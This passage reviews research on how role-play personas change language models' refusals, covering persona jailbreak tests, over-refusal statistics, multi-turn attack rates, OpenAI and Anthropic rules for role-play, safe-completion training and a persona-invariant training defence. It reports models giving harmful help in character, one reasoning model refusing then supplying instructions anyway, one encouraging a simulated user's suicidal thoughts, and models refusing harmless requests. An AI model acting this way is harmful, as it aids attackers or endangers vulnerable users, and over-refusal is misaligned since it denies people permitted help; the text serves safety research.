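Zhang and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which missed some. In the main run, a second filter caught replies that discussed hate speech in the abstract or attached a disclaimer. These made up another 8.6% of outputs across the eight models and 14.0% of Claude's. The refusal rates in the table may therefore be somewhat too low.

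All three models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer models have since replaced them. Evidence on models from 2026 comes mostly from smaller tests. In *Hannibal Mistral*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, an independent researcher gave 30 questions from StrongREJECT to models from the French company Mistral and to five mid-sized comparison models. An automatic grader scored each reply from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. Without a persona, two Mistral models released in March and May 2026 averaged 0.03 to 0.04 and refused 93% to 97% of the questions. With a persona, every Mistral model averaged between 0.45 and 0.51, while the comparison models averaged about 0.04. The researcher read a sample of the high-scoring replies to check that they contained real harmful content.

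Thirty questions is a small sample, but the gap is much too large to be chance. The two newest Mistral models looked as safe as their competitors until they were assigned a character, so a test without personas can miss the problem. Villains raised the scores most, but heroes such as Gandalf and Hermione Granger also raised them in most of the Mistral models. Every character prompt used the same template, so its wording may account for part of the effect.

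Llama-3.1-8B was one of the comparison models that barely changed, although Li and colleagues had found a fivefold rise in it. The two tests used different personas, questions and judges, so a rate from one does not carry over to the other. The post also describes an exchange in the reasoning mode of Mistral's own chat service, where the model reasoned that it had to refuse, then gave detailed instructions anyway.

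Telos' *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* covers more companies but only one situation. In May 2026, Telos ran twelve frontier models ten times each through a harmful role-play in which the user, still inside the fiction, begins to show real distress. Only one of the five providers had a flagship range that handled it consistently. A model that passed all ten runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, so the result is better evidence that the problem persists than that any provider has solved it.

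### Personas that raise refusal

A cautious persona might strengthen refusal, just as a villainous one can weaken it. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave models a "Safety Monitor" persona and tested them on JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts designed to get past safeguards. A small Qwen model's refusal rate rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. A much shorter description of the same persona produced about half that increase.

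The protective persona's effect depended on the model. Refusals rose from 19.0% to 29.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at 68.4% in Mistral-7B. Two small models trained to reason by imitating the larger model DeepSeek-R1 refused nothing, with or without the persona. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the imitation training, which contained no safety examples and apparently erased the refusals that the original models had learned. If they are right, a protective persona can increase refusals only in a model that has already learned to refuse.

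Hu and colleagues also tried personas with no obvious bearing on safety, such as experts in mathematics, coding and writing. Averaged over all twelve personas and three sets of harmful prompts, the refusal rate was 59.4% in Qwen, compared with 60.3% at baseline, and 53.1% in Llama, compared with 52.9%. Refusals in these models therefore depended on which persona was used, and having a persona made almost no difference in itself.

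More refusals are an improvement only if the refused requests are harmful, and these three sets could not test that. *Over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, has to be measured separately, because a model that over-refuses would look safe in a test made up only of harmful tasks. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) shows that over-refusal varies among recent models. With no information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash refused 0% of harmless tasks, GPT-5.2 refused 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8%.

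The researchers then described the user to the model instead of giving the model a persona. A short biography that disclosed a mental health condition tended to increase refusals of harmful tasks, but in several models it also increased refusals of harmless ones. When the researchers added a prompt meant to defeat the safeguards, the biography no longer reliably helped.

### What happens over a long conversation

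Most of these tests consist of a single question. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from the sitcom *The Office*, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary tasks such as planning a trip or finding a recipe.

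Running a new conversation for every test question would have cost too much, so the researchers generated each conversation once, chose ten points from its beginning to its end, and asked the test questions separately after each point. To test safety, they used XSTest, which pairs harmful questions with harmless ones that sound similar, such as "How do I kill a Python script?", which asks how to stop a program.

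At the start, models with a persona refused fewer of the harmful questions than models without one, and more of the harmless ones. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the harmful questions, approaching the rate of models without a persona. They also refused more of the harmless questions, but only in the interviews. For example, a model playing a witch was at first willing to discuss how to stage a massacre for a television show, but refused after a long interview.

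The models improved on harmful questions largely because they gradually stopped playing their characters. As the conversations went on, their replies came to resemble those of the default assistant, especially when the user was asking for help with tasks. By the last round, the researchers found 41% fewer distinctive word patterns separating their replies from the default assistant's. In these conversations, however, nobody was trying to keep the models in character or lead them towards harm.

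The judge agreed reasonably well with one of the researchers (κ = 0.65 over 250 ratings), but its instructions were to count any attempt to engage with a question as not refusing. When a model playing Michael Scott was asked about sniping a politician, its reply treated "sniping" as criticism and discussed exposing the politician's failings. This harmless reply counts as a failure to refuse. Similar replies may account for some of the initial gap between persona and baseline.

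Long conversations about routine tasks tend to weaken an assigned character, but emotionally intense ones can weaken the default assistant. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with no assigned persona. The models stayed close to the default assistant during coding and writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. In a separate case study, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

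Users who press for harmful content also succeed more often over several messages. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4. Attacks over several messages succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time, respectively. The attacks used many strategies besides personas, so these rates don't measure the effect of personas alone, but they suggest that a single-question test will underestimate what a persistent user can get from a model playing a character.

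### What a single rate hides

Zhong and Li scored the same replies in several ways, which shows how much the choice of scoring method matters. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B after they added the compliant persona to its activations.

| Way of scoring the replies | Result |
|---|---|
| No stock phrase of refusal | 98.4% |
| Bypass: not a refusal, and harmful according to at least one of two judges | 42.2% |
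| Unsafe according to Llama Guard | 41.9% |
| Average StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 1 | 0.07 |
| Average score for usable detail, from 0 to 3 | 0.61 |

A researcher who counted missing refusals would conclude that the safeguard had almost totally collapsed, while one who used only the StrongREJECT score would conclude, as Zhong and Li point out, that the model was still largely safe. The 56.2% of replies that were degenerate also don't fit into either category if replies are divided only into refusals and successes. Counting them as successes makes the persona look much more dangerous than it is, and counting them as refusals makes the safeguard look much stronger than it is.

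An average score can hide how many replies give detailed help. On the scale for usable detail, 1 means general background or warnings, 2 means at least one useful detail in an incomplete answer, and 3 means several concrete steps. An average of 0.61 could mean that 61% of replies gave only general background and the rest gave nothing. It could also mean that about one reply in five gave several concrete steps and the rest gave nothing, which would be far worse. Zhong and Li also stopped every reply after 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, so longer replies might have given more usable detail.

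A refusal rate does not measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Hu and colleagues' two imitation-trained reasoning models refused none of the JailbreakBench prompts, but their answers were not necessarily all harmful. A model can answer a dangerous question vaguely or incorrectly, or turn it into a joke.

The largest problem for steerable pluralism is that most harmful-response rates count offensive opinions together with operational content. Suppose a model playing the activist writes 100 replies, and a judge calls 60 harmful because they praise burglary and another 10 harmful because they explain how to defeat a lock, for a rate of 70%. A safeguard that suppressed 50 of the replies praising burglary would cut the rate to 20% and look like a great success, even though all the instructions would remain. A safeguard that removed only the 10 sets of instructions would do exactly what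 was wanted, but the rate would fall only to 60%.

A test that is meant to guide the design of safeguards should therefore report at least the following separately, with and without the persona:

- how often the model took on the character at all
- refusals of harmful requests, and refusals of harmless ones
- operational content, graded by how much usable detail it gives
- text that is harmful in itself, such as threats or targeted hate
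- offensive viewpoints that come with no practical help
- incoherent or off-topic replies

The results should also be broken down by character and type of question, since an average over angels and demons describes neither.

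## Refusal rules that limit content and leave viewpoints open

A developer who wants to allow the activist's speech but not the instructions for the locks could use a rule that judges each answer by what it contains and what it could enable someone to do, regardless of whose view it expresses. Under this rule, the model may not explain how to defeat a lock in any character's voice. It may write a speech in which the activist praises break-ins, or one in which an opponent praises breaking into the activist's office.

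A model can break this rule by refusing to write the speech because the activist's opinions are extreme, or by supplying the lock method because the activist would know it. Personas make both mistakes more likely. A developer who tracks only the rate of harmful responses may stop the model from giving the lock method by training it to avoid activists altogether.

The rule doesn't determine where the limit on content should be. A company could forbid every mention of locks or allow trade manuals about them, and either policy would follow the rule if it applied to all speakers alike. The rule also doesn't require a model to treat every opinion as equally likely to be true. A model can say in its own voice that the earth is round and still write a good monologue for a flat-earther.

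Context still matters because it affects what an answer could enable. A user who says they are planning a burglary tonight has revealed how they would use the answer, whereas the activist's hatred of laboratories belongs to a character. Role-play makes the two harder to tell apart because the user types both.

### Checking a model with matched pairs

A tester can check whether a model follows the rule by requesting the same task from opposing viewpoints and comparing how often the model refuses each side. The two requests should differ only in viewpoint. Suppose the tester pairs the activist's speech with one by a laboratory director who defends animal testing. If the model refuses only the activist's speech, that may be because only that speech defends a crime. A better match would be a speech by a supporter of animal testing who wants to break into the activists' office and destroy their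 files, because both speeches would then defend the same offence.

The tester also needs pairs in which both characters explain how to get past a lock. The model should rarely refuse the speeches and often refuse the lock methods, and for each kind of request its refusal rate should be the same for both viewpoints. The refusal rates matter as well as the difference between viewpoints, because a model that refused everything would show no difference.

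Pairs in which the model treats both sides alike cancel out. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which the model refuses only side A, and c the number in which it refuses only side B. Then:

gap = (b − c) / n

95% margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

For example, a model might receive 500 pairs of requests and refuse both requests in 15 pairs, only the activist's in 40, and only the opponent's in 20. It would then have refused the activist 11% of the time and the opponent 7% of the time. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the model probably treats the activist more strictly, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

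A gap of zero in refusal rates can also mislead. A model that refuses one side on immigration and the other on gun control may refuse both sides equally often overall. It may also accept both requests but write a rousing speech for one speaker and three hedged paragraphs for the other.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test for both this kind of unevenness and refusals. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, across nine kinds of task, such as essays and jokes. A judge model assessed whether the two replies in each pair were equally thorough and engaged, whether they acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether the model had refused. The judge rated 94% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's pairs and 95% of Claude Opus 4.1's as even-handed, and the models' refusal rates were 3% and 5% respectively. These refusal rates are low, but a pooled rate of 3% could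 consist of 6% on one side and none on the other. Anthropic was also testing its own models and used one of them as the judge.

The test covered political requests in general, so it is only indirect evidence about a model playing a character. Its measure of whether a response acknowledges the other side would need to change for role-play, because an acknowledgment that improves an assistant's explanation of a policy would weaken its portrayal of an activist at a rally.

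OpenAI illustrates its fairness rule with a matched pair. A user asks the model to score a proof of Pythagoras' theorem by a student named Mike, then submits the identical proof under the name Maria. Both should get a 5. The rule mainly covers demographic details and protected traits, but the same method works for opinions.

### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec comes close to the content rule in most places. Its chain of command ranks root rules above any persona, and it tells the model not to let lower-ranking messages change how it interprets higher-ranking rules. It lists tactics the model should resist, including moral appeals, clever arguments, commands to ignore earlier instructions, and attempts to confuse the model into role-playing someone else. Even a system message announcing a special "safety testing mode" does not unlock prohibited content.

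OpenAI sorts content into three groups. Only sexual content involving minors is *prohibited* in all circumstances. *Restricted* content includes detailed, actionable steps for dangerous or illegal activities, and private information about people. The model may translate or summarise restricted material that a user supplies, but it may not add to it, even for a historical or educational purpose. *Sensitive* content, such as erotica and gore, is acceptable in suitable contexts, including artistic ones. Writing forbidden material backwards, in cipher or in another language does not change its status. By the same logic, a chemist in a novel can discuss methamphetamine and its dangers but can't recite a working recipe for it.

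OpenAI restricts opinions much less than content. It bases this on intellectual freedom, which it describes as the freedom to have, hear and discuss ideas. It also argues that a model should not avoid topics in a way that, if repeated often enough, could shut some viewpoints out of public life. A popular chat model's refusal affects far more people than one librarian's because the model repeats it to everyone who asks. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly presents intellectual freedom as the ability to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions.

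The model should therefore generally present any viewpoint a user asks for. OpenAI's examples include a case for limiting city buildings to three storeys, a critique of OpenAI and an argument that Stalin was a good leader. In role-play and creative work, the model should go along without imposing an objective point of view.

Several of the examples in the October 2025 version form near-pairs that show where the limits lie:

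| Subject | The model should provide | The model should decline |
|---|---|---|
| Violent politics | An argument that Stalin was a good leader | A pamphlet to persuade young people to join ISIS |
| Elections | A persuasive speech for a candidate, for a general audience | A letter that plays on a particular neighbour's insecurities |
| Insults | A roast of a short, balding professor, at his own request | Taunts about a schoolmate's sexuality |
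| Shoplifting | Common methods that a shopkeeper should look out for | Tips for getting away with it |
| Explosives | The volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius | The same volume, for a user who wants to build the bomb |

The elections row fits the content rule well because the limit depends on how the text would influence its target, regardless of the politics. OpenAI also anticipates users adopting a persona. In its example, a user who describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate.

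The requests in the explosives row are for identical content. The formula is in any school textbook, so withholding it protects nobody. OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping someone who has stated a criminal purpose would implicitly endorse that purpose. This departs from a pure content rule because the refusal depends on the user's intent, but a pacifist and a militarist with the same plan would still get the same refusal.

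The shoplifting row is weaker because a thief can pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI admits that this is not ideal, but it considers withholding all knowledge that somebody might misuse impractical and relies on its usage policies to address such misuse. It also limits the shopkeeper's answer to a list of methods, without detailed instructions. That limit does more to prevent harm than relying on the user's claim about their job.

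A criminal purpose stated by a character may not be the writer's own. A thriller writer might have a bomber ask an accomplice for the volume of a sphere. If the model treats the bomber's purpose as the writer's, it will refuse a harmless line of dialogue, but if it never attributes a character's purpose to the writer, a user can present a real plan as fiction. This uncertainty matters mainly for answers that would be harmless on their own, because the content limit already excludes instructions for building a bomb.

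### The October 2026 revision

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of its stronger defaults. Only an explicit request for a perspective overrides that default, as in the example of the Democrat and the Supreme Court. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* quotes the company's reason, which is that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

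Requiring an explicit request only partly protects users from being steered without knowing it, because developers can make the request too. A developer's choice of viewpoint can then leave the user with fewer viewpoints. In an example from the 2025 version, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks whether it believes in affirmative action gets a plain "No" and may not know that the developer chose the answer in advance. OpenAI generally allows this, but it wants to keep outside developers from slipping bias into ChatGPT itself, where users expect objectivity.

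The new version also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". Infobae attributes the change to the variety of settings in which OpenAI's models now work. The new name also suits personas, because a rule addressed to "the assistant" might seem to lapse when the model is playing someone else, whereas "GPT" still refers to the model in any persona.

thezvi complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. The criticism fits some of the older examples too. Few people would hesitate over the three-storey buildings or the ISIS pamphlet. An activist who urges a crowd to enter a particular laboratory tonight falls somewhere between them, and neither example is much help.

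### Anthropic's constitution

Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares the revision to how Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution. thezvi thinks the companies' approaches are diverging, with OpenAI relying on rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue. Their methods clearly differ on role-play, at least.

In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to an actor who takes different parts but keeps the same values. Companies that build on Claude can give it another name and personality. Anthropic wants Claude to be able to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that people who do hold it would recognise. The constitution's honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay or a villain's monologue does not count as lying. But Claude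 should break character if someone is using the role-play to get it to act against its values, or if the role-play seems to be harming the user.

In the running example, both companies would presumably want the speech written and the lock method withheld. OpenAI would do this by ranking the persona below a rule about actionable steps, and Anthropic by asking Claude to recognise what the persona is for. A ranked rule is easier to test with matched pairs, because the tester knows in advance which answers should be the same. Judgement may work better in situations that nobody anticipated, but it depends on the model's values staying constant while it plays a role, and measurements by Lu and colleagues showed that a model can drift from its default character as it takes on a role.

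### Stricter limits for teenagers

Some limits depend on the user's age. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles for users aged 13 to 17, added in December 2025, under which the model refuses to take part in self-harm or in immersive role-play that is sexualised or violent. According to ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens*, the ban on first-person romantic or sexual role-play holds even if the prompt is fictional, historical or educational. A fictional setting can make sensitive material acceptable for an adult, but the concern for a teenager is the experience of the role-play, and the teenager is still taking part whatever the setting.

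These limits restrict the form in which a model can present a perspective, but they don't favor any viewpoint. A teenager may still ask for the case for or against almost anything. If OpenAI applies the ban as broadly as ContentGrip describes, it would prevent a fifteen-year-old from rehearsing Juliet opposite a chatbot.

This rule will also affect some adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the under-18 rules and offers adults a way to verify their age. This errs on the side of protecting children, but it means some adults must prove their age before they can write a love scene with ChatGPT.

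### Training with safe completions

Developers still have to train the model to follow the rule. The usual method taught a model to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. This works for openly malicious requests but works poorly when intent is unclear, and a persona makes intent less clear almost by design.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI proposed judging the answer instead, in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). A *safe completion* is a reply that helps as far as the content rules allow. The model learns to answer harmless requests directly. If a full answer would be risky, it gives whatever part is safe, such as a general explanation without working details. If it can't safely help at all, it declines and suggests something else. An answer goes too far when it provides *meaningful facilitation*, which means it would give someone real help in causing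 harm. Mentioning a dangerous subject doesn't by itself meet that threshold.

During training, one grader scores each reply for helpfulness, h, and another scores it for safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

Suppose the user asks, in the middle of the role-play, how the activist would get into the laboratory. With invented scores, three possible replies might earn the following:

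| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activist explains how to defeat the lock | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The activist explains why they would break in, without a method | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives any response with a safety score of zero a total of zero, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is perfectly safe, but it also scores poorly because it is unhelpful. Training therefore pushes the model towards writing about the activist's motives, as the content rule requires.

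The outcome depends heavily on what the safety grader counts as unsafe. If it gave the account of the activist's motives only 0.1 because burglary is a repugnant cause, the reward would fall to 0.07, and the bare refusal would score higher. A fourth reply, a bland summary of the animal-rights debate with a helpfulness of 0.4 and a safety score of 1, would earn a higher reward than the in-character answer if that answer's safety score dropped below about 0.57. A grader that moderately penalizes offensive opinions would thus train the model to give dull answers, and the refusal rate might not change.

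Partial credit can cause the opposite problem. A reply that gave away one useful detail about the lock and scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would earn 0.72, slightly more than the clean answer. To prevent this, the grader has to lower the score sharply once a reply meaningfully facilitates harm, even if it crosses that threshold by only a sentence.

Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they trained otherwise comparable models with either safe completions or the older refusal method. They also compared GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, with its earlier model o3. In both comparisons, the models trained with safe completions were safer, especially on *dual-use* requests, which could serve either a good or a bad purpose. Their remaining failures were less severe, and they were substantially more helpful. The controlled experiment is the better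 evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much besides their safety training.

The researchers grouped the test requests by whether the user's intent was benign, dual-use or malicious. Neither comparison isolates the effect of having the model play a character. There is some reason to expect the benefit to carry over, because the reward depends on what the response gives away, regardless of who is speaking. But the graders are present only during training. Afterwards the model has to recognise meaningful facilitation for itself while continuing a text in which the speaker wants to help.

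OpenAI adopted safe completion as the refusal style of its Model Spec in September 2025, according to the release notes. In the examples that followed, the model declines to explain how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, but offers to explain how to appeal the insurer's decision. It also declines to write the ISIS pamphlet, but outlines how such pamphlets work and how to spot someone being drawn in by them. A character can do something similar without leaving the story. The activist might refuse to discuss methods with a stranger but keep talking about the animals.

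### When the view is part of the harm

Some answers do harm through the view they express. Removing the character's opinions and checking what is left works in the lock example, but here it would leave nothing to check. Developers can still try to treat these cases as content, with varying success.

Invented statements attributed to real people are the easiest content to restrict without restricting viewpoints. Suppose a user asks for a press release in which a laboratory's director, a real and named person, confesses to torturing animals. The press release is harmful because it presents invented words as genuine. A forged endorsement would deceive readers in the same way, so a rule against such forgeries can ignore the opinion expressed. The same rule would allow a mock interview for a debating student, since nobody would take it for a transcript.

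A reply doesn't always show how someone will use it. OpenAI makes honesty a default that users can explicitly override, and a user writing satire may have the model invent official statistics. OpenAI relies on its usage policies to deal with people who use the results to mislead others. A stricter model would prevent some forgeries, but also a good deal of parody. A compulsory label such as "satire" is a reasonable compromise, although it is lost when someone copies only the text below it.

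Whether a response encourages self-harm depends more on the reader. A model can give the arguments for legal assisted dying, or voice a Stoic philosopher who regards suicide as an honourable exit from an intolerable life. The same speech addressed to a user in despair could contribute to their suicide. OpenAI's root-level rules forbid encouraging or enabling self-harm, and its examples show how context can change the answer. A question about where to buy rope is normally trivial, but if the user has just lost their job and can't pay the rent, the model should respond with concern instead of a list of shops.

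OpenAI extends this reasoning to delusions. If a user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts, the model may acknowledge the feeling but shouldn't confirm the belief. A paranoid narrator in a short story can make the same claim without hurting anyone. OpenAI's rule is arguably a content rule, because it limits what the answer does to a particular person and leaves the idea open to discussion elsewhere. One objection is that nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it is harmful. A developer who accepts the rule has to accept that the model will watch for signs that a user asking for fiction is in distress, and will sometimes interrupt a novelist who is well.

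Recruitment propaganda is a harder case because arguing for a cause is close to recruiting for it. OpenAI's Stalin and ISIS examples differ partly in function. The ISIS pamphlet asks young people to join an organisation that kills, whereas an essay on Stalin's industrial policy has no such purpose. On that reading, the rule limits content, and a model should decline any text designed to recruit people into a violent group, whatever the group believes.

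But OpenAI's wording of the rule also bars content that *praises* or *endorses* extremist agendas that promote violence, as well as content that aids them, and praise expresses a viewpoint. Deciding which agendas are extremist also takes political judgement. A history student might ask for a leaflet by a member of the French Resistance in 1943, calling on young men to take up arms. The leaflet would recruit for violence as openly as the ISIS pamphlet does, yet most people would want the model to write it. They could point out that the organisation no longer exists, which affects what the leaflet could enable. Many would also say that the Resistance was right, but a viewpoint-neutral rule can't include an exception for that reason.

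Targeted hate fits the principle least well. There is still a reasonable argument for treating it as content, since slurs and dehumanising language injure the people they describe, as threats do, and a rule can protect every group equally. OpenAI's examples are consistent in this respect. The model should refuse to list reasons for putting Christians in camps, taunt a gay pupil, or write a flatmate advertisement that excludes white people. It may write one that excludes parents, whom the rule doesn't protect.

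The exceptions weaken the argument that these rules restrict only content. OpenAI allows the model to quote a line from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet if it labels the line as propaganda and explains why it is dehumanising, but not if it quotes the line without criticism. The quoted words are the same in both cases, so the rule depends on the model's stance towards them. This is a narrow restriction on viewpoint, and it would be more honest to defend it as one. Supporters can say that the harm is serious and that the rule excludes few views. Critics can reply that people sincerely disagree about when harsh criticism of a religion becomes hatred of its followers, so a company that draws the line will sometimes be judging the opinion itself.

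Matched pairs can show whether the model applies the same limit to every group, but not whether that limit is right. This is hardest to judge for fiction. OpenAI lists artistic contexts among the exceptions for erotica and gore, but its exception for hateful material covers only critical, analytical and educational uses that don't endorse it. A convincing bigot in a novel endorses hateful views in dialogue, even if the book as a whole does not.

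## Making refusal hold whatever character the model plays

A content rule helps only if the model follows it while playing a character. Two defences from 2026 act on the model directly to make this more reliable. Persona-Invariant Alignment trains the model to minimise a persona's influence on whether it gives harmful help. Activation capping leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the model's activations as it writes.

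Developers who instead banned the most harmful characters could miss some, because a character's effect depends on the rest of the prompt. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) measured how five personas changed harmful-response rates in seven models under three attack methods. In Llama-2-7B, a conscientious persona raised the rate by 4 percentage points under one method, by 56 points under another and not at all under the third. Highly conscientious characters had been among the safest in the personality tests of Llama-3.1-8B, so a list of dangerous personas would probably have left this one out.

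### Training the model to ignore the persona

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, proposed Persona-Invariant Alignment in May 2026. (They are a different team from the one behind *Persona Non Grata*, whose first author is also called Li.) They begin with a hypothesis about how an ideally aligned model would behave. If a request is harmful, the chance of a safe reply should be about the same with any persona as with none:

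P(safe reply | persona, request) ≈ P(safe reply | request)

The persona can still affect how the model phrases its reply. The activist might angrily refuse to answer the question about locks, and a butler might refuse with regret, as long as both refuse as reliably as the default assistant.

To bring a model closer to this ideal, Li and colleagues use its own persona-free answers as a teacher. Most chat models refuse a harmful request when a user makes it directly, so there is usually a good answer to copy. During training, the model processes the same request with and without a persona, and pays a penalty for the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

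KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(y) × ln(T(y) / S(y))

Here T(y) is the probability that the teacher, the model without a persona, gives reply y, and S(y) is the probability that the model with the persona gives the same reply. The sum runs over all possible replies. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise, and is measured in *nats*.

Suppose there are only two possible replies, refusing and complying. The default assistant refuses 98% of the time, but the activist refuses only 40% of the time. The penalty is then

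0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.40) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.60) ≈ 0.81 nats

If training raises the activist's refusal rate to 95%, the penalty falls to about 0.01 nats. The last few points of difference add almost nothing to the penalty, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove them. In practice, the training compares probabilities for individual tokens instead of whole replies, but the principle is the same.

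The teacher and the persona are the same network, so training could also close the gap by making the default assistant as compliant as the activist. To prevent this, Li and colleagues treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed in each update, so the penalty can change only the answers given with a persona.

The order of T and S in the formula matters too. This version, called *forward* KL, weights each reply by how often the teacher gives it, so training heavily penalizes the model if it never gives a reply that the teacher often gives. With the order reversed, the model might settle on a single stock refusal for everything. Li and colleagues chose the forward version to preserve the teacher's full range of safe replies. However, their proof uses the reverse divergence. It shows that this divergence, averaged over personas, sets an upper limit on how much the persona can influence the reply.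 They prove no such limit for the forward version, so the support for it is experimental.

Matching the teacher is not enough in itself, since a model that explained locks to everybody would match perfectly. The full training objective therefore has three terms:

total loss = preference loss + α × fine-tuning loss + λ × KL loss

The preference term applies a standard method, *direct preference optimisation*, to pairs of safe and harmful replies to the same harmful request. It makes the safe reply more probable relative to the harmful one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. The fine-tuning term trains the model on good answers to harmless requests so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1 and λ to 1.

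The researchers trained the model on 35,000 examples. In 10,000 preference pairs the harmful request came with a persona, and in another 10,000 it did not. The other 15,000 examples were harmless requests, and a larger model rewrote the answers to a third of these, each in the voice of a random persona. These harmless persona examples matter for steerable pluralism. If personas appeared in training only alongside harmful requests, the model could learn to treat any persona as a warning sign and refuse harmless requests that use one, such as a student's request for help with a debate.

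### How well the training worked

Li and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on seven sets of harmful requests, using adversarial personas not used in training. A safety classifier called WildGuard judged the replies. They compared their method with ordinary preference training, ordinary fine-tuning and three existing defences. SmoothLLM runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results, self-evaluation has the model check its own reply, and Self-RedTeam trains a model against attacks it generates itself. They measured over-refusal on five separate sets of harmless requests, and the table gives averages across the sets.

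| Defence | Qwen: harmful replies | Llama: harmful replies | Qwen: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 30.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Preference training only | 44.7% | 15.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 12.2% | 7.5% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 33.6% | 24.0% | not reported | not reported |
| Self-evaluation | 21.7% | 8.0% | not reported | not reported |
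| Self-RedTeam | 34.0% | 20.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Persona-Invariant Alignment without the KL term | 9.9% | 7.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| Persona-Invariant Alignment | 5.4% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 17.9% |

The full method had the lowest harmful-response rate in both models, but the KL term contributed less than its place in the theory would suggest. Preference training and fine-tuning together cut Qwen's rate from 60.1% to 9.9%. Adding the KL term cut it by another 4.5 points, about 8% of the total fall, and the share in Llama was the same. The term did nearly halve Qwen's remaining harmful replies, which makes it worth including if it adds little overhead.

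The price was about four more refusals per hundred harmless requests in Qwen and five in Llama. Li and colleagues credit the KL term with keeping this figure down, since without it Qwen refused 11.4% of harmless requests instead of 9.1%. Most of that difference comes from a single set of 100 prompts, on which refusals fell from 25 to 16. In Llama the term made almost no difference, and fine-tuning alone led to fewer refusals than the full method. The harmless requests also apparently came without personas, so the figures don't show how often a trained model refuses a harmless request in character. (The researchers tested role-play separately and found that scores barely changed.)

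The defence was weakest against a collection of internet prompts that already contained tricks for getting past safeguards. With a persona added, the trained Qwen still gave harmful replies to 17.6% of them and the trained Llama to 13.3%.

One sample reply shows how a model can refuse in character. Before training, Qwen, playing a roguish trickster, answered a request for bomb-making instructions in thick slang. After training, it declined, hinted at having seen such things go wrong, and suggested building a model rocket or learning to code. The reply keeps a little of the character's worldliness, but the slang is gone and the advice is conventional.

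### Copying the default assistant's mistakes

Persona-Invariant Alignment belongs to a family of methods called *consistency training*. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, described the general form seven months earlier. Irpan and colleagues trained a model to treat a plain request the same way as a "wrapped" version of it, such as the same request inside a role-play. The model supplies its own target answers, so developers don't have to rewrite a library of example refusals whenever their policy changes. But Irpan and colleagues point out that the method only makes existing good behaviour more robust and doesn't teach any new good behaviour. If the default assistant explains a certain kind of lock to anyone who asks, consistency training will make the activist persona explain it too.

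The KL penalty can even discourage caution. Suppose that the default assistant refuses only 60% of some class of dangerous requests, and that a cautious character refuses 98% of them. The penalty is

0.60 × ln(0.60 / 0.98) + 0.40 × ln(0.40 / 0.02) ≈ 0.90 nats

This penalty is higher than the one for the activist who refused only 40% of the time when the teacher refused 98%. On its own, the KL term would push the cautious character towards answering more often, and a protective persona like the "Safety Monitor" would become less useful. In the full method, the preference term counters this by favouring the safe reply with or without a persona, but it cannot correct every mistake. After training, Qwen still gave harmful replies to 24.2% of a set of deceptively worded requests with no persona added, down from 45.8%.

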